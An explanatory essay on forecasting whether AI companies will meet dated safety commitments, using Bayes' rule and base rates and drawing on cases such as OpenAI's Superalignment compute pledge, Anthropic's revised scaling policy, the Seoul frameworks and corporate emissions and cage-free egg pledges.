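# Estimating when AI developers will meet their safety commitments from their own progress reports

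## Safety commitments, progress reports and the problem of reading them

Companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes publicly promise to finish a piece of safety work by a stated date, such as publishing a risk policy before a summit or securing their internal systems against theft by the middle of next year. Such a promise is a dated commitment, whether the company calls it a commitment, a goal or a target. Until the date arrives, outsiders learn about the work mostly from the company's own progress reports, which are statements of how far the work has come, including notices that it is finished, changed or dropped. The problem is to estimate from these reports how likely the company is to meet the commitment, and to revise the guess at when it will do so, taking into account that the company chose what to write and when to publish it.

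The best-known example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul. The UK government announced on May 21, 2024 that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, had agreed to them. Each company would publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it measures the severe risks of its models. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework was to give the thresholds at which the company would deem a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated, and the steps it would take to stay below them. The company would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds, and it would be open about how it was carrying out its commitments. Most of these commitments have no deadline, but companies were to release details of the thresholds before a successor summit in France in early 2025. The UK government's *New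 commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the same summit as the deadline for the frameworks themselves. The government added signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page as late as February 7, 2025. By that December, the evaluation nonprofit METR counted four additions to the original sixteen, and twelve companies with a published policy, in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

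Other dated commitments are narrower. The public list of safety goals from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, is called the Frontier Safety Roadmap and includes a policy proposal on independent evaluators, due December 15, 2026. Some commitments have recurring deadlines. Anthropic's first safety framework called for model evaluations every three months.

Outsiders want to know early whether a developer will meet a safety commitment because they make decisions that rely on it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, dropped a commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic also thinks it plausible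 that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. If the safety work is late but the capability arrives on time, the company will be running those systems without protections it had planned on. A regulator or board that sees this coming six months ahead has options that it will not have at the deadline.

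### Where progress reports come from

Statements about dated commitments mostly appear in documents that developers write for other purposes. The law requires some of these documents, and companies write others voluntarily.

California's governing law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It covers developers of frontier models, meaning broadly capable models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order seeking a uniform national policy threatens the law. California was still implementing it in August 2026, when the Governor's Office of Emergency Services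 (Cal OES) had a portal open for the filings, as described on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, from September, still lists the duties as current.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when enforcement by the European Commission begins. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can decline to sign and show compliance some other way, but a company that signs accepts the Code's reporting terms.

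Risk Reports and roadmaps come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework whose version 3.4 dates from July 2026. No statute requires them. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, hoped that other developers would adopt both.

| Channel | Who writes it | How often | What it must contain | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card, which can serve as the California Legislature's "transparency report" | The developer | At or before the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model | Intended uses and restrictions; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Trade secrets and material sensitive for cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons; the developer must describe and justify the cuts and keep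 the full text for five years |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | In-house experts draft it; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it | Every 3–6 months | Threats, test results, protections, overall risk, roadmap changes and missed goals | Legal, proprietary, hazardous or private material; the company discloses each cut and aims to give a brief reason |
| Anthropic's roadmap | The company | No fixed interval | Goals, and updates on whether the company achieved them | Sensitive intellectual property and details useful to attackers; staff, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text |
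| Framework update under SB 53 | The large developer | Review at least yearly; publication within 30 days of a material change | The new text and a justification for the change | The same categories as for system cards |
| Internal-use filing under SB 53 | The large developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | All of it: the filing is confidential |
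| Framework under the European Commission's Code | The signatory | Confirmation at least two weeks before a model goes on the market; reassessment at least every 12 months | Protections in place and planned, risk tiers, and a changelog with each update | The Code guarantees unredacted access to the EU's AI Office, within five business days |

Little of this bears directly on whether a company will meet a date. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including risk thresholds and the security of unreleased models, but a schedule of future safety work is not one of them. Signatories of the European Code must describe planned measures, but only at a high level. The Code does call for estimates of when a company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. These estimates may be ranges or probability distributions, and they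 must include assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office therefore receives no comparable forecast of when the safeguards for such a model will be ready.

A date on a voluntary roadmap probably has no statutory force either. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, which would seem to include any deadline in it. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic addresses its statutory obligations in a separate compliance document. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the roadmap items as public goals, "not hard commitments", and says the company will openly grade itself against them.

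The Risk Report comes closest to a full progress report, because Anthropic commits to covering in it any failures to meet its roadmap goals. The rules for drafting it have loosened slightly. In February 2026, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each draft. By July, it said instead that it would seek comprehensive internal feedback, which it might also use to improve the report.

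Framework updates can also disclose missed commitments, but they need careful reading because the same update may change the commitment. An October 2024 entry on Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists four ways the company had fallen short of its first framework. One was a round of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month interval had ended. The company said the delay had allowed better testing, and in the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. A reader who checks only the new interval would not see that the evaluations were late, though trivially, under the old one.

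The internal-use filings are the most frequent of these documents, but outsiders cannot read them. The state is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from January 1, 2027, though according to the National Law Review these will cover critical safety incidents, which are reported separately.

### Bayes' rule

Suppose a progress report does appear, and it consists of the sentence "this work is on schedule". How far should it move a reader's estimate? Probability theory has a general answer, Bayes' rule, which has nothing to do with AI in particular. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 50% probability is odds of 1:1 and a 75% probability is odds of 3:1. The rule is:

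posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a reader holds before reading the report, and the posterior is the probability after. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the work is on course than if it is not. In symbols, with C for "on course" and R for the report:

P(C | R) / P(not C | R) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | not C)]

Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the work is on course. She thinks this developer would publish such a sentence this month with probability 60% if the work were on course and 20% if it were behind. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so reading the sentence moves her odds from 1:1 to 3:1. Her probability that the work is on course is now 3/(3 + 1) = 75%.

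Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 commitments like this one, 50 are on course and produce 30 such sentences, while the other 50 are behind and produce 10. Readers therefore see 40 such sentences, 30 of which come from work that is on course.

The posterior depends on the prior. A reader who began at 20%, or odds of 1:4, would end at 3:4, or about 43%. She can look for a prior in the record of earlier pledges, but the likelihood ratio is much harder to estimate because the same words can have a different ratio when another developer writes them. If another developer writes "on schedule" 60% of the time when the work is on course and 50% of the time when it is behind, perhaps because the project lead is an optimist, the ratio falls to 1.2, and a reader who began at 50% would end at about 55%.

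The ratio also depends on when the report is written. Eleven months before a deadline, a team that will miss it may not know that yet, and will write "on schedule" about as readily as a team that will succeed. The ratio is then close to 1, and even an honest report is almost no evidence of whether the team will meet the deadline. A month before the deadline, a team that is far behind usually knows it, and would have to mislead people to write the same thing. A statement that a policy requires every few months is also different evidence from one that a company volunteered when it had good news.

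Several reports can be combined, but not always by simply multiplying their ratios. If two reports each have a ratio of 3 and the second rests on fresh evidence, they take even odds to 9:1, or 90%. If the second merely copies the earlier assessment, its ratio is near 1 and the estimate should stay around 75%. The second report's ratio has to compare how probable that report is in each case, given that the first has already appeared.

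All of this depends on the denominator of the ratio, the probability of seeing this report if the work were behind. Readers don't observe that probability directly, and it depends on how a particular developer writes when it is late. There seems to be no published estimate of it for any AI company.

### Why the ratio is hard to estimate

A reader has few reports to work from. A twelve-month commitment will span about two to four of Anthropic's Risk Reports and perhaps one yearly framework review. The log on Anthropic's roadmap page has entries from only six days between April and October 2026, spread over several goals, and one entry corrects a typo. With so little evidence, a single misjudged ratio can dominate the final estimate. Learning a developer's habits also takes a long time, because a reader can't check a report against the outcome until the outcome is known.

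Within the limits in the table, the company decides which goals to make public, which developments deserve an update and which lines to remove. Many of its reasons for withholding information are good. For example, publishing details of its current defences could help attackers. But a forecaster may not be able to tell whether the company left something out for security or because the news was bad. Companies have the most legitimate reasons for withholding information about their security work, which is also some of the work outsiders most want to follow.

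Nearly all the documents above are owner-written reports, meaning that the team or company responsible for the date also wrote the account of progress towards it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic "sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and decides what to redact". This can distort a report even when everyone acts in good faith. Anthropic says it publishes its goals partly as a "forcing function", a way to get departments with other priorities to coordinate, and it wants the goals to be "ambitious but achievable". A date chosen to make people hurry is not a neutral forecast of when they will finish, and those who chose it have reasons to keep describing it as realistic. But they also know the most about the state of the work, so a forecaster who discarded their reports would have very little else to use.

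## Deciding what counts as meeting a commitment

Bayes' rule revises the probability of an event, so a reader has to define the event before she can use the reports to estimate its probability. This takes some work because developers write safety commitments in ordinary prose and often change them before the deadline. If a company does related but different work, readers can disagree about whether it met its commitment, and so give very different probabilities even when they agree on the facts.

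### The Superalignment pledge

A promise OpenAI made in 2023 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a commitment has been met. On July 5 of that year, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team would work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. Its goal was to solve the "core technical challenges" within four years. OpenAI also said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly specialised chips) to the problem over the same period. Leike told the podcast host Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the deadline meant mid-2027.

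The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that its computing budget never came close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

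But OpenAI did not withdraw the pledge. That summer, *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from Senator Schatz's office, asked whether the company would honour its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". According to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, OpenAI answered that it would, over multiple years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

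Forecasters have written several questions about the research goal, with different tests for whether it has been met. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) depends on OpenAI's own announcement, and more than 200 forecasters put the chance at 1%. On the prediction market Manifold, *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* left the decision to Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, but the answer would be no if the team dissolved before he thought it had succeeded. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* required less than a full solution, and its creator admitted that the test was subjective and promised not to bet. Both markets have settled as no, while the Metaculus question runs until June 2027.

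Traders in a smaller market, *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, put the chance that OpenAI admits the problem remains unsolved at 23%. The two current figures come from different crowds and cover different periods, so adding them gives only a rough estimate. But if there is a 1% chance that OpenAI announces success and a 23% chance that it admits the problem is unsolved, then the most likely outcome, at about three in four, is that it does neither, and a forecaster with no rule for that case couldn't decide whether the commitment was met.

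### Writing the rules in advance

A reader can avoid most of this trouble by writing down a few rules before any progress report arrives. The first is to copy the commitment's exact wording on the day the company publishes it, because later versions drift. OpenAI's 2023 text supports part of what Altman said a year later. The company wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so it never promised the full 20% to the Superalignment team. But it also described that team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, which makes it hard to count all safety work towards the 20%. Altman's version also left out "secured to date", which limits the commitment to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, probably a small fraction of what it has now. Read literally, his version therefore promised more compute but allowed it to be spent on a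 wider range of safety work.

Anthropic has issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since February 2026. It keeps the old versions online, often with a marked-up comparison, so its earlier wording is easy to recover.

Compound promises need splitting. OpenAI's pledge contained a research goal and an allocation of computing power, and it could meet either one without the other. It had also warned that the research was "not guaranteed to succeed", a warning it did not attach to the computing power. A single probability for the whole pledge can be no higher than the probability of its least likely part:

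P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

If the research goal has a 1% chance, the whole pledge has at most a 1% chance, even if OpenAI is certain to deliver every chip. Multiplying the two probabilities would be wrong, because a team with less computing power is less likely to solve the problem.

Each part then needs a description of the evidence that would settle whether it was met. Nobody had agreed on one for the computing power. A person familiar with the team told Kahn that the promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1–2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured could do 100 units of work a year. The team closed after about ten months, by which time it should have received roughly 17 units on the first schedule, 4 on the second and 1 on the third. What Kahn's sources described clearly breaches the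 first schedule but may not breach the third.

Somebody also has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that solving the problem included convincing "the machine learning and safety community". That is a demanding standard, but a community has no procedure for announcing that it is convinced. Anthropic's current policy has a similar gap. It says developers should make a "strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic presumably decides whether its own argument qualifies. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review will cover only procedure, so it could establish whether a report came out on time but not whether the safeguards in it were any good.

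Finally, the reader needs a date for judging that is somewhat later than the deadline, because evidence often arrives late. She should also check that the deadline matches the company's own. The Metaculus question closes on June 30, 2027, but four years from OpenAI's announcement is July 5. If OpenAI announced a solution on July 2, it would have met its own deadline, but the question would still resolve as No.

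### How Anthropic replaced its pause commitment

The rules above are for promises that have a deadline and don't change before it. Anthropic's best-known promise had no deadline, and the company replaced it before it took effect.

The first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched levels of AI capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In a passage that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready.

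Williams and Freund found that the first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that it would then admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

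Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause language. Anthropic now lists what it will do regardless of competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It separately lists stronger measures that it recommends to the whole industry but says it cannot promise alone. To compensate for dropping the pause language, it added the Risk Reports and the roadmap of public, non-binding goals. An appendix keeps two narrower promises to delay models that could automate the work of large research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can already make that argument, until it matches them. Mowshowitz notes that the appendix leaves out the situation he thinks most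 likely, in which a close competitor has worse safeguards.

Anthropic's main stated reason was that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic also said in its announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the strongest protections might be impossible without help from governments. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models fell short of the thresholds, because reaching a threshold would trigger a pause, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

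### Is a revised commitment a broken one?

Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. He points out that the policy had always allowed for revision, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for this. Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he still counts the promise as broken. He quotes one critic, Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and thinks the honest word for what Anthropic is doing is "intending". He also complains that vague language has replaced precise language throughout.

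Williams and Freund were negative at first but became somewhat more favorable. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they saw less of a loss than others did. They see the main change as one to the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. They prefer this to a promise that the company would not have kept, but they worry that other developers will adopt the weaker starting point without the new reporting.

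Other developers had made similar changes by the summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts review and grade AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks generally. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be careful with the panel's view that the changes were harmful. It matters less for whether Anthropic's change happened, since Karnofsky himself calls the move away from implied pause commitments the biggest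 change in the new version.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Even if Anthropic is right that a lone pause would do more harm than good, the old promise ended without being kept, and anyone who had planned around a pause can no longer rely on one. A forecaster should therefore score the original wording first, then treat the new wording as a separate commitment starting on the day of the revision. Otherwise a company could keep a perfect record by rewriting each promise it was about to miss.

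Promises that depend on competitors are legitimate, but the definition of meeting them has to include the condition from the start. A forecaster then estimates whether the condition will arise and whether the company will act if it does. If the condition never arises, the company has neither met nor missed the promise. Some conditions are too vague to assess this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently endorsed the option of a pause if developers in several countries stop together, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals do not define what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

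### Six ways a commitment can end

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. That is a sensible rule for a company to set itself, but outsiders can rarely check whether the company follows it, because that depends on the company's motives. The outcome states below depend instead on what the company publicly did. Most of the hard cases are real examples.

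| Outcome state | Rule | Hard case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met on time | The company did everything in the original wording by the deadline | A company promises to "launch" ambitious security projects and starts two tiny ones the day before the deadline (invented) | Met on time, because "launch" asks for no more than that |
| Met late | The company did the same work after the deadline but before the judging date | Anthropic's round of evaluations that finished three days late | Met late; the forecaster also records the length of the delay |
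| Met in altered form | The company did recognisably the same work but changed its scope, amount or method | OpenAI gives the promised computing power to safety work of every kind (hypothetical) | Met in altered form, because the original purpose was superintelligence alignment |
| Replaced | The company withdrew the commitment and put another in its place | Anthropic's pause commitment, which the company removed before it ever required a pause | Replaced, even though Anthropic never had to choose between pausing and breaking its word |
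| Openly retired | The company said publicly that the commitment no longer held and put nothing in its place | In 2024 Anthropic stopped promising to protect its less capable models from distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs), explaining that they were not yet dangerous enough | Openly retired, however good the reason |
| Dropped without notice | The judging date passed with no finished work and no public statement of a change | Anthropic's promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance, which it gave up in a document that few people read | Not dropped without notice; see below |

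The last case was contentious. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped this promise as needlessly complex and promised instead to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, a freelance journalist argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The journalist later clarified that the company's web page of past versions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up PDF linked from that page did discuss it. Under the rule in the table, the PDF counts as public notice, and since Anthropic offered a substitute, the promise counts as replaced. A reader who thinks a linked PDF is not enough notice could reasonably require notice on the page itself, as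 long as she sets that requirement before she knows which companies would fail it.

The table has no row for commitments whose deadlines have not passed. OpenAI's promise of computing power belongs in that group until July 2027, whatever happened to the team. If the date passes and OpenAI publishes no account of how it used the chips, the forecaster will need a rule for that case too. The simplest rule is to count a commitment as unmet if nobody can confirm by the judging date that it was met.

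### Reporting a strict and a lenient probability

Even good rules leave some choices open, and a forecaster can show how much those choices matter by estimating the probability under both a lenient and a strict definition. For example, a lenient definition would count OpenAI's promise of computing power as met if OpenAI says by July 5, 2027 that it has used the promised amount on safety work of any kind. A strict definition would require OpenAI to have used that amount on superintelligence alignment and to have published figures that show this.

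The following numbers are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that OpenAI will meet the lenient definition, since a fifth of its 2023 computing power is probably not much by its present standards. If it does, she gives a 40% chance that the work really was on superintelligence alignment. If that is also true, she gives a 25% chance that the company will publish figures to show it. Her strict probability is:

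0.80 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.08

The same person, with the same facts and opinion of OpenAI, can thus estimate either 80% or 8%. Narrowing the purpose lowers her estimate from 80% to 32%, and the possibility that outsiders won't be able to check accounts for the rest of the drop.

The likelihood ratio of a report depends on the definition of meeting the commitment as well as on the developer. OpenAI's assurance to the senators in 2024 should have raised the probability under the lenient definition, because a company that intends to claim success would probably write such a letter. It should have barely changed the probability under the strict definition, because a company that was spending the computing power on other kinds of safety work could have written the same thing.

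A forecaster should publish both numbers, each with its definition. Averaging them would give 44%, which is not the probability of either event. If the two numbers are close, the commitment was probably worded clearly enough to publish only one.

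## Setting the starting estimate from earlier pledges

Once a reader has defined the outcome, she needs a starting estimate for it. The company's own date is an obvious but unreliable choice, because people are bad at predicting when they will finish their own projects.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in the late 1970s. In the best-known test of it, from 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even their predictions for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged only 49 days. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. In other experiments, the same researchers found that people underestimated how long they themselves would take, but not how long others would. When predicting their own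 work, people mostly thought about the steps of their plan and seldom about how long similar work had taken them before.

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to start from how a set of similar projects turned out, and adjust only as far as the details of the new project justify. Forecasters now call this reference-class forecasting, and the similar projects are the reference class. Kahneman liked to illustrate it with a textbook he helped write in Israel. The team guessed it needed about two more years. He asked one member, an expert on school curricula, how comparable teams had done. The expert, who had also just guessed about two years, said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished the book eight years later.

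Bent Flyvbjerg later made the method routine for large construction projects. Under guidance he helped write for the UK's transport ministry in 2004, railway planners add 40% to their cost estimate if they can accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% if they can accept only a one-in-five chance.

None of these studies concerned AI companies or public promises, and a student's private guess is different from a date that a company picks for publication. So a forecaster shouldn't reuse the studies' numbers, but she can follow their procedure by starting with how similar pledges have ended.

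### Turning a count into a probability

The base rate is the share of comparable pledges that companies met. A reader can use it directly as her prior if the record is long, but a short record can give absurd results. For example, if a developer has made two pledges and met both, the base rate is 100%. No later report can lower that prior, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, which are infinite.

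The usual solution is to treat the underlying rate, p, as unknown, and to describe what the reader believes about it with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). The two numbers act like pledges that she had already seen companies meet (a) and miss (b) before she started counting. Suppose she then looks at n pledges and finds that companies met m of them. Bayes' rule combines the two:

prior belief about p: proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1)

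chance of m met out of n: proportional to p^m × (1−p)^(n−m)

revised belief about p: proportional to p^(a+m−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−m−1)

The last line is another Beta distribution, Beta(a+m, b+n−m), and its mean is the probability that companies will meet the next pledge of the same kind:

(a + m) / (a + b + n)

A reader with no opinion can set a and b to 1, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The estimate for the developer that met two pledges out of two is then 75%.

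The Seoul commitments provide a real count. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the signatories have published, has finished safety frameworks from nine of the sixteen original signatories and a draft from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The list has no date, but it predates OpenAI's revision of its framework in April 2025, so it shows roughly where things stood at the February deadline. With a = b = 1 and nine met out of sixteen, the prior for a similar pledge is:

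(1 + 9) / (1 + 1 + 16) = 10/18 = 56%

Counting xAI's draft would raise the estimate to 61%. With only sixteen pledges, there is about a 95% chance that the underlying rate is between 33% and 77%. Only the mean matters for forecasting a single pledge, but the wide range means that a few more cases could change the mean a good deal. Four more misses, for example, would lower it to 45%. The range should be even wider, because the formula treats the sixteen results as independent, whereas the companies had the same deadline and could watch each other.

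A stricter definition of meeting the commitment gives a lower estimate. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled all components of the commitment. Six out of sixteen gives a prior of 7/18, or 39%. Meta is among the ten although it had published a framework, so the difference in how the two counts classify it depends more on what it had promised than on what it did.

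Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had safety frameworks before they made the pledge at the Seoul summit. Anthropic's first policy was already eight months old. A forecaster estimating how often companies produce something new by a deadline should leave these three out. Six of the remaining thirteen signatories met the commitment, which gives a prior of 7/15, or 47%.

METR's later total, twelve of the twenty companies that have now signed, differs only because Nvidia published a framework and xAI finished its draft later in 2025. Six companies had published nothing. METR lists the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework is for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu), and it urged Mistral, the French developer,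 to publish a full one. So most companies that missed the deadline by more than a few months seem to have missed it for good, which matters when a forecaster is choosing between "met late" and "dropped without notice".

### What the AI scorecards measure

The most thorough check of AI companies' promises covers an earlier set, the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They accepted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

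The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average score for this was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

It would be a mistake to use 17% as the prior for a security pledge. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, whether because the company had done nothing or because it had not described what it did. Roughly:

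score = share of companies that do the work × share of those that publish evidence of it

A score of 17% could mean that half the companies secure their weights and a third of those describe how, or that only 17% secure them and all of those describe how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the reader's definition of success requires public evidence, as a strict one might, the low score is closer to what she needs. Under a lenient definition, it is probably much too low.

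Some scores are too high. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically received the points for watermarking such content, which helped fourteen of the sixteen companies get full marks. Every company also got credit for having a forum to share information, because all of them belong to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute.

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent, with evidence up to June 3, 2026, and covers nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are even harder to turn into a base rate because the reviewers judged companies against an absolute standard of good practice and weighted the indicators as they saw fit. Readers therefore cannot infer from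 Anthropic's C+ what share of its promises it kept.

The index also depends on what companies disclose. The institute admits it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and it doesn't assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely publish it. It sent all nine companies a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave reviewers more evidence to credit, and the grades alone don't show which explains the ranking.

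Neither scorecard records whether a company met a deadline. The White House commitments had no deadlines, and the index grades companies' current practices. METR's list also doesn't distinguish a framework published a year early from one published six months late.

The scorecards are more useful for comparing companies. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged about 40%. Among the Seoul signatories, all six of those members had a finished framework on METR's early list, but only three of the other ten did. These gaps are a reason to give a large American developer a higher prior than the overall count suggests, at least for a pledge to publish something. But reputations can change quickly. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions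 of the index, so a forecaster should give more weight to recent conduct.

### Emissions targets and cage-free eggs

So few dated AI safety pledges have known outcomes that a forecaster has to look at other industries. Two large records exist, one on carbon emissions and one on eggs. Both consist of voluntary, dated public promises by companies, and in both cases outsiders relied heavily on the companies' own reports.

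Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their target, and 320 "disappeared", meaning the researchers could find no information about the outcome. That leaves 633 that reported success. The abstract of the final paper, published in *Nature Climate Change* (Lu 2025), gives the same numbers of missed and disappeared targets.

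The base rate depends almost entirely on how a forecaster treats companies that stopped mentioning their targets. Leaving them out gives 633 of 721 targets met, or 88%. Counting their targets as unmet gives 633 of 1,041, or 61%. Leaving them out assumes that they did about as well as the companies that reported a result, which is hard to believe. *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) gives the example of Finnair, which did not mention its old target in its financial statements when 2020 arrived and had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045. Under the previous section's rule for unconfirmed commitments, the base rate is 61%.

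Even 61% may be generous. The successes are self-reported, and the pandemic cut many companies' emissions in 2020 without any effort on their part.

The researchers also checked how easily an outsider could have learned of the failures. They found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged that the company had fallen short. The media covered three of the failures. Someone who built a base rate from news stories would have found three failures among more than a thousand companies.

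The egg pledges are a lesson in how a large and apparently solid base rate can mislead. Over the past decade, more than 2,700 companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and advocacy groups keep count of who follows through. According to Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier by July 2025. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* puts the number of companies with such pledges at 1,147. That is about 1,055 met, and the Beta formula gives:

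(1 + 1,055) / (1 + 1 + 1,147) = 92%

With so many cases, the standard deviation is less than one percentage point. More than 1,000 further pledges were due in 2025, and Sarfas wrote that the record "bodes well" for the hens.

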